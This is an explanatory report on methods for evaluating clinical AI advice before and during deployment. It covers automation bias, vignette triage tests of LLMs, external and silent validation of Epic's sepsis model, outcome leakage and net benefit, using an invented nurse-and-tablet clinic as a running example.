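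How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they use it. After the advice, the nurse agrees with the tablet on 87 of the 100 cases. She would also agree on 87 if she adopted 13 pieces of correct advice and resisted no wrong advice, but she would score only 72. If she adopted 24 and resisted all 11, she would still agree on 87 but would score 94. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found a similar problem in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81 percent, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans often kept their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

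### How much wrong advice to include

Five out of 11 is weak evidence of how well anyone resists wrong advice, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. Small numbers can also mislead in the autism study, where Leroy and colleagues report that when the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67 percent of the time. The published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

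Designers can get more data on how users respond to wrong advice by including more of it than a clinic would see, but then they have to adjust the overall score for the clinic's error rate. In the 100 cases, the nurse was right in 77 of the 85 with correct advice (91 percent) and 5 of the 15 with wrong advice (33 percent). If the tablet is wrong about only 5 children in 100 at the clinic, her expected score is 95 × 0.91 + 5 × 0.33, or about 88, while the tablet alone would score 95. This assumes that she reacts to advice in the clinic as she did in the test, but she may become less watchful when errors are rare.

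The order of the cases also matters. A nurse who sees three wrong red screens in her first five cases may distrust the tablet for the rest of the session, while one who starts with 20 correct screens may stop checking the advice. Designers can vary the order between nurses, or start everyone with a run of correct advice to imitate the first weeks of use.

### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

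Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues used such a run of correct advice. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the system credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
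|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have hidden the value of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists would make these errors in a hospital, because 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the ratings. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the others, part of the drop in accuracy was due to that difficulty.

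In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) could check for that problem because they also recorded answers without AI. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students, who classified each as a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid without acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made these up so that the "AI" was right on 18 photographs and wrong on 3.

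| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

The three photographs with wrong advice were harder even without it. Participants working alone got 41 percent of them right, compared with 67 percent of the others. The wrong advice lowered accuracy on the three to 25 percent. Because there were only three, choosing different photographs could have changed the result considerably.

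In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56 to 36 percent when they received wrong suggestions, yet the researchers write that these suggestions did not mislead this group. They seem to base this claim on an index of automation bias, which is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. Any value above 1 counts as harmful. The experienced doctors scored 0.9, which means they gave up right answers almost as often as they kept them.

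The paper also gives the number of decisions in each category, which allows the same calculations as in the invented table. When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 decisions, or 51 percent. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 148 of 322, or 46 percent. These counts need some caution because they add up to 70 percent correct with AI support, while the paper's headline figure is 75 percent.

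In another 284 decisions, participants were right at first, saw an AI suggestion that agreed with them, and then gave a wrong answer. Wrong advice can't explain these changes. Some participants were probably guessing, and guesses change from one viewing to the next. The study had no group that judged the photographs twice without AI, so it can't show how many of the other changes also came from guessing.

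A system can also mislead users by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but it is a good reason to include false green screens for seriously ill children in the nurse's test, as well as false red screens, because accepting a false green screen is the more dangerous mistake.

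### Nurses' trust and their decisions

A pilot study with mostly nurses as participants resembles the rural clinic more closely. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians in the United States 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

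Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones (112 of 680). Overall, they made the right choice 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted every recommendation, so their own judgment helped somewhat.

The nurses trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but still accepted half of them. A questionnaire only about trust would have suggested that the nurses were noticing the errors.

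Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing the recommendation. A nurse who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the study can't show how much harm the advice did. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their qualifications. Half of them had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers lowers the share of correct advice that participants rejected from 16 to 13 percent. A test with a time limit should record "no answer" as a separate result, because a nurse who runs out of time has neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

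The nurses and physicians in this pilot learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which real operators seldom do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such feedback makes. People answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some people this was always the right answer, and for others it was always a wrong one until the final question, which measured how much they had come to rely on the LLM.

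When people got feedback after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right assistant 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People had not learned from the conversations alone that the wrong assistant was always wrong.

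A test that gives operators feedback can make them look more careful than they will be at work. If the clinic plans to send nurses monthly reports on the children they referred, the designers can test one group with similarly delayed feedback and another with none. The participants in the first experiment were undergraduates answering questions on physics, probability and logic, so nurses may be better at spotting bad medical advice without help.

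The format of the advice also affects how persuasive it is. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an LLM persuaded people much more than a fixed message giving the same answer. If the finished product is a chatbot, its designers can't test it by showing people fixed messages.

### What a deliberately wrong system can prove

The five film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues included 3,132 people. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the researchers chose a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that nobody could explain the results as people sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

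This design is well suited to showing that access to AI can lead people to abandon correct answers or stop saying "I don't know". People's confidence also rose while their accuracy fell. Chance or selective reporting is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers directly replicated one experiment and preregistered four of the five.

Of the 100 cases, the experiments cover only the rows in which the system is wrong, so they can't show the overall effect of AI advice. They also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because researchers would have to give them both. In the experiment where people could ask for the AI's answer, access to it lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. If the AI were wrong on only 1 question in 20 and people behaved the same way, that loss would lower their overall accuracy by 0.85 points. A gain of 0.9 points in accuracy on the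 other 19 questions would offset it.

Participants may also remember wrong advice after a test ends. Jones and colleagues told people beforehand that the study involved some deception and planned to explain it fully afterwards. Researchers who test an interface with nurses should do at least this much, and should go through every wrong recommendation with them before they return to work.

### An LLM, a patient and lost information

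When patients describe their own symptoms, a user test also has to cover what they tell the system. The Kopka trial left this out because its researchers entered the cases themselves. A larger University of Oxford trial, reported by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, included it. In 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. One scenario described a student with a sudden, very severe headache.

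Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

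The LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The LLMs alone chose the right action in 56.3 percent of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants in all four groups tended to choose care less urgent than the scenario required.

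The conversations show where the information went missing.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The figure in the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, largely because the LLM did not get the facts it needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant added more later. Someone with a severe headache may not know that its sudden start matters, but a doctor would ask about it.

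Participants lost at least another 34 points between the second row and the third by leaving the right suggestion out of their final answer. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they picked out relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The LLMs made mistakes too. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

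Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests, neither of which would have predicted these results. In the first, they gave the LLMs 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly scored above the 60 percent that a human needs to pass, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. Exam questions already contain the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried patient or whether the patient understands the answer.

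The researchers then ran 300 conversations with LLMs playing the patients in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and probably passes on the details more completely than a person would. Simulation may still help developers find obvious faults quickly, but it can't replace people in the final test.

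The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, so the trial doesn't show what they would do when frightened or in pain. The trial also ended in October 2024, and the three models it tested are now old. Newer models do better on medical exams and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores will help real users. Developers who plan to offer a newer model to patients should repeat the Oxford test with it, because they can't predict how their users will do from its exam scores or the 2024 results.

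### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI was better than people. The nurse's 100 cases follow the second pattern, since she scores 70 alone, the tablet scores 85 alone, and together they score 82.

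Those experiments used systems that are now several years old, and more recent reviews have not found a simple remedy. Raees and Papangelis counted 7 studies in which a safeguard or similar change improved how people relied on AI, 5 in which it worsened it and 6 with no clear effect. They also found that researchers still measure reliance in different ways, which makes studies hard to compare. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with narrow detection tasks because a doctor can quickly check the spot the system has marked, but no trial has tested this explanation directly.

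A test on past cases can't show that the nurse should always follow the tablet, even if she scores 82 with it and it scores 85 alone. The written record contains little beyond the readings that the tablet already uses, so it leaves out much of what the nurse would add at the clinic. She can't see from a page that a boy is limp, or hear from his mother that his sister had meningitis last week. The designers can make the test fairer by adding short videos of children and notes on what their parents said.

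## Comparing the advice with outcomes before anyone acts on it

In the user test, the designers chose the cases and decided how much of the advice would be wrong, so the test can't show how often the tablet will be wrong at the clinic. Three further checks can help estimate this before any child's care depends on the tablet. The table lists them from least to most realistic, and the more realistic checks are usually more expensive.

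| Check | Cases | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | Experts write them and decide the right answers | Whether a known danger, or one changed detail, leads to wrong advice | How often real patients would get wrong advice |
| Past records from other sites | Real patients with recorded outcomes | How accuracy varies between places and kinds of patient | Whether the same data would reach the tool in time on a working day |
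| Silent trial | Patients arriving now, while staff can't see the advice | How often the advice is right in the place that will use it | What staff would do with the advice |

### Constructed cases and ChatGPT Health

Constructed cases, also called vignettes, let designers test an AI's advice on dangers that are too rare to wait for. A rural clinic may see one child with meningitis in a year, but designers can write 20 such cases in a week. They can also change a single detail in a case and see whether the advice changes.

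OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give the public guidance on their health, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published a test of it the following month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as lack of transport, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers.

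In cases with one right answer, the AI did worst when the patient needed either the least or the most urgent care. It was right in 93.0 percent of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, but in only 35.2 percent when the patient could stay at home and 48.4 percent in emergencies. In the other 51.6 percent of emergency responses (33 of 64), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Advising less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage.

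The 52 percent figure comes from 64 responses to just four vignettes, which described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. The test therefore exposed a serious fault in two situations, but it can't give an error rate for emergencies in general, because running the same asthma attack 16 times under slightly different conditions shows little about other emergencies.

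Ramaswamy and colleagues found that reassurance from family or friends made the recommendation more likely to shift in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 13.3 percent of responses with reassurance and 3.3 percent without it (odds ratio 11.7, 95 percent range 3.7 to 36.6). But only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts after reassurance stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. The effect was not significant in the clear cases.

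The most useful result may be that an irrelevant detail switched off a safety feature, which an accuracy score would have hidden. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none.

### When the answer format changes the error rate

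*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one version of each of the 60 vignettes. It varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
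|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

All of the free-text under-triage in the rewritten cases was advice to get seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't check. Two LLM judges had to fit this advice to the four-level scale, and often put it under "24 to 48 hours".

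The retest doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. In every format, most of the models' responses also under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, although the three physicians in the original study had agreed that the patient did. A vignette test measures agreement with the people who set the answers, so designers should have several experts label the cases independently and report where they disagree.

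A single message also leaves out the rest of the conversation. About 60 percent of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. This would still be easier than real use, since the Oxford trial found that patients often leave out important facts.

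Later vignette tests have their own traps:

- **The mix of cases:** Six LLMs averaged 89 percent accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. A rule that sends everyone to hospital would have scored 50 percent and missed no emergency.
- **Confidence:** In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave high confidence with all 23 of their under-triaged emergencies. A system that abstained only when its stated confidence was low would have caught none of these errors.
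- **The choice of disease:** ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. That looks much better than 52 percent, but the cases were all respiratory questions and the product was different, so the two figures don't measure improvement.

### Past records and the Epic Sepsis Model

Past records make it possible to test the model on real patients instead of ones the experts invented. These records are most informative when they come from places that weren't involved in building the model, as the history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

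*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared the Epic model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, the figure Sánchez cites. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the cut-off the researchers examined, sensitivity was 33 percent and positive predictive value was 12 percent. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of stays, so in every 1,000 stays the model flagged about 190 patients, of whom 23 had sepsis, and missed another 47 who had it.

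According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more patients. It can't change the AUC, which takes every cut-off into account.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget describes a review of Epic's prediction tools that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

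The model performed worse than Epic's figures partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined success differently. Epic had developed the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is probably because very ill patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so the readings are less useful for telling who has it. A later version of the model showed the same pattern within one group of hospitals. Its AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments,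 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### A model retrained at each hospital

Epic released that later version in 2022, and hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients before they use it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the cut-off in each system so that the model found 60 percent of sepsis cases.

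| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

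The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but one site's cut-off still can't be used at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, which are more common at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon.

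The last row affects how to read the others because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model found about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 percent. Staff may recognise many of these patients without help, but a hospital should know that the tool doesn't cover them.

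The estimated extra work depends on what evaluators count. If they count each patient once, staff would assess four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they count every score above the cut-off and check whether sepsis followed within four hours, staff would assess 24 to 69 alerts per case. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences if the alert repeats every time the score is high, so designers should report both.

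### Monsoon forecasts and what farmers already knew

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly forecasts to 38 million farmers, giving the probability that continuous monsoon rain would start in their area in the coming weeks. Farmers who plant after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The researchers behind the forecasts therefore defined the start of the monsoon as the first wet spell not soon followed by a long dry spell.

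Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI weather models' forecasts of the start of the monsoon with rain-gauge records. The monsoon starts only once a year, and many of the models were trained on data from 1979 to about 2018, so few recent seasons were left for a fair test. The researchers used 2019 to 2024 and added 1965 to 1978, although the weather data used to start each forecast may be less accurate for years before satellites. In the main farming region they studied, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. No model was best everywhere, and the models' probabilities were generally too high.

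Masiwal and colleagues also criticise tests that start every forecast shortly before a known event, because such tests can hardly reveal false alarms. The designers of the nurse's tablet would make the same mistake if they tested it only on children who turned out to be seriously ill.

Beating the historical average is too easy a test for a monsoon forecast, because farmers can already see whether the rain has come. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region where the monsoon has not started by 26 June. The historical dates alone give a 9 percent chance that it will start in the following week, but an estimate that also accounts for its not having started yet gives 42 percent. The researchers required forecasts to beat this second estimate before anyone sent them to farmers. The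 AI models failed this test at longer lead times, so the researchers combined two of them with the estimate, and the combination passed.

The 2025 season was a hard test, because early rain in the south gave way to a dry pause of more than two weeks. The combined forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20 percent better than that of the fixed historical dates. This somewhat overstates their skill, because the fixed dates are the weaker comparison and did badly in an unusual year. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the improvement was only 5 to 10 percent. Aitken and colleagues report that the forecasts also outperformed the stricter estimate in 2025, but this was a single season.

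Researchers could still judge the forecasts fairly after farmers had received them, because they had published each forecast when they made it and farmers' actions don't affect when the rain comes. A sepsis alert is harder to judge once it is in use. It can prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and because many definitions use these orders to identify sepsis, they can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because staff at all four health systems were receiving alerts.

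### Running a silent trial

A silent trial avoids this problem by hiding the advice. The nurse enters each child's readings and cares for the child as usual, while the tablet stores a score that she can't see. The researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the children. Because the tablet works with live data, the trial also reveals slipped sensors, missing entries and readings that arrive too late.

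*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model in nine US hospitals. The software scored patients every 15 minutes for more than five months without showing staff the scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters, and the researchers compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

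| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Reported positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise both the AUC of 0.94 and the positive predictive value of 11.4 percent, even though they come from different definitions of severe infection. The designers of the nurse's tablet should therefore write down their definition before they see any results. For example, they could count an infection as severe if it is on their list and a hospital doctor who doesn't know the tablet's score diagnoses it within seven days of the visit.

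The length of that period matters. Two days might miss an infection that was present at the visit but developed slowly, while a month would include infections the child caught afterwards. Treatment can also hide an outcome. If the nurse gives antibiotics on the first day and the boy recovers, the infection may never be confirmed, and a correct red score will look like a false alarm.

### Predictors that leak the answer

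An input variable leaks the answer to a model when it records that someone has already recognised the problem. Suppose the clinic's nurses measure oxygen a second time only when a child worries them. A model could learn to treat two readings as a sign of danger. It would look accurate on past records, but its warnings would only reflect what the nurses already suspected.

Researchers quoted by the University of Michigan (2024) suspected that some of the first Epic model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. In a study described by Dutta and colleagues, Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment began.

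In a silent trial, the model can use only data available at the time, but a clinician may still have acted before the model produced its score. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis using only scores from before the first relevant order. When Dutta and colleagues did this for the second version, accuracy barely changed for scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. For scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result is a reason for more caution. Part of the fall may be because the analysis included different patients.

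### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Hospital records can miss infections in children who go home. In the invented clinic, 10 of the 820 children with a green result have a severe infection. Suppose the nurse refers four of them on her own judgment and the other six go home. If the researchers use only the hospital's records, they will find 4 infections among the 820 green results, or 0.5 percent, instead of the true 1.2 percent. If the hospital records all 90 infections among the children with a red result, sensitivity will appear to be 96 percent instead of 90 percent.

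Sepsis studies have a similar gap. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as not having it. If the model correctly flagged that patient, the alert would count as a false alarm.

Phoning a sample of families after green results, as suggested for the nurse's feedback, would help fill this gap. The researchers should also report how many families they couldn't reach. If they reach 270 of 300 families and find no infections, they can't assume the other 30 children had none, because a mother may not answer if she is in hospital with her son. Three infections among those 30 children would put the rate among all 300 at 1 percent.

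### How many cases make a green result reassuring

Finding no missed infections doesn't prove that there are none. If the true risk behind a green result is r, the chance of seeing no infections in n children is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Children with a green result and a known outcome | Infections found | Upper 95% limit on the risk |
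|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

With 30 children, a perfect record is compatible with a risk close to the clinic's 10 percent base rate, so the green result may mean almost nothing. A perfect record with 300 children means the risk is probably no higher than about 1 percent. Only children with a green result and a known outcome count towards these totals. If 70 percent of children get a green result and the researchers reach 90 percent of their families, they need to enrol about 480 children to get 300.

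Even a good tablet may miss an infection. In the narrower green band that the designers adopted, 4 of 700 children had an infection. At that rate, there is about an 82 percent chance of finding at least one infection among 300 children. One infection in 300 would raise the upper limit on the infection rate to about 1.6 percent. The designers should decide in advance what limit they will accept, because they will be tempted to explain away a single case afterwards.

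### Net benefit

The designers also need to know whether the tablet is better than what the clinic could do without it. Net benefit answers this by counting the infections a policy finds and subtracting a penalty for each unnecessary referral:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × w) ÷ number of cases

The weight w is the harm of an unnecessary referral divided by the harm of a missed infection. It equals threshold ÷ (1 − threshold), which is 1/9 for the tablet.

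Suppose the clinic already follows a simple rule of referring any child with a danger sign or fast breathing. Among the 1,000 invented children, the rule finds 80 of the 100 infections and refers 180 other children unnecessarily. The original two-colour tablet finds 90 infections and refers 90 other children unnecessarily. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 children.

| A missed infection is as bad as | Tablet | Existing rule | Refer everyone | Refer no one |
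|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unnecessary referral | 0 | −100 | −800 | 0 |
| 9 unnecessary referrals | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 unnecessary referrals | 89 | 78 | 91 | 0 |

At 9 to 1, the tablet's net benefit is 90 − 90 × 1/9, or 80, which is equivalent to finding 80 infections with no unnecessary referrals. But replacing the clinic's existing rule adds only 20 to the net benefit, which the clinic has to weigh against the cost of tablets, training and repairs. At 99 to 1, the tablet in its current form is slightly worse than sending every child to hospital, if the hospital has room for them. The ratio therefore has to be settled before the trial, or someone could choose whichever row favours the tablet.

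The same calculation works for the silent sepsis trial. At a cut-off of 9 and with the Sepsis-3 definition, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4 percent and flagged 19.3 percent of patients without sepsis. That is about 24 true alerts, 187 false alerts and 5 missed cases per 1,000 encounters. Acting on the alerts is better than assessing no one if a missed case is more than about 8 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, and better than assessing everyone if it is less than about 150 times as bad.

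Hospitals don't rely on an alert alone to catch sepsis, however, so the fairest comparison is with what staff already notice. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version correctly flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. Where the median was shortest, half of the correct alerts gave staff less than an hour and a half of extra time.

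## Field trials with real operators

Suppose the nurse's tablet has done well in its user test and silent trial. The designers know that nurses understand the colours and that the colours are usually right at the clinic. They still don't know whether fewer children will die or become seriously ill. To find out, they have to give the tablet to some nurses, withhold it from others and compare what happens to the children.

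### From correct advice to better outcomes

In the invented clinic, 100 of 1,000 children have a severe infection, and the original two-colour tablet shows red for 90 of them. Suppose the nurse would have referred 80 of the 100 without the tablet. Most of the correct red screens are then for children she would have referred anyway, so the tablet can help only with the 20 she would have missed.

| Step | Children |
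|---|---|
| Infected children the nurse would have missed alone | 20 |
| Tablet shows red for them | 12 |
| Nurse changes her plan and refers them | 6 |
| Family reaches the hospital | 5 |
| Earlier treatment prevents death or lasting harm | 2 |

A tablet that detects 90 percent of infections therefore helps 2 children in 1,000. But on these figures, it also shows green for 2 of the 80 children she would have referred. If she sends one of them home because of that result and he is harmed, the tablet's benefit is halved.

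A silent trial can fill in the first two rows, and a user test gives a rough idea of the third. Only a field trial fills in the last two. It also shows whether the nurse still reads the messages after a month of false alarms.

### Whom to randomise

Random assignment matters because nurses who volunteer to use a tablet may already be more careful than those who don't. Trial designers can randomise children, nurses or clinics.

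| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Child | The two groups are very similar, so the trial needs the fewest patients | The nurse may use what she learns from the tablet on children assigned to no tablet |
| Nurse | Each nurse works in one way throughout | Nurses differ in skill, and colleagues talk to each other |
| Clinic | Staff with and without the tablet rarely mix | With few clinics, chance differences between them can hide or imitate an effect |

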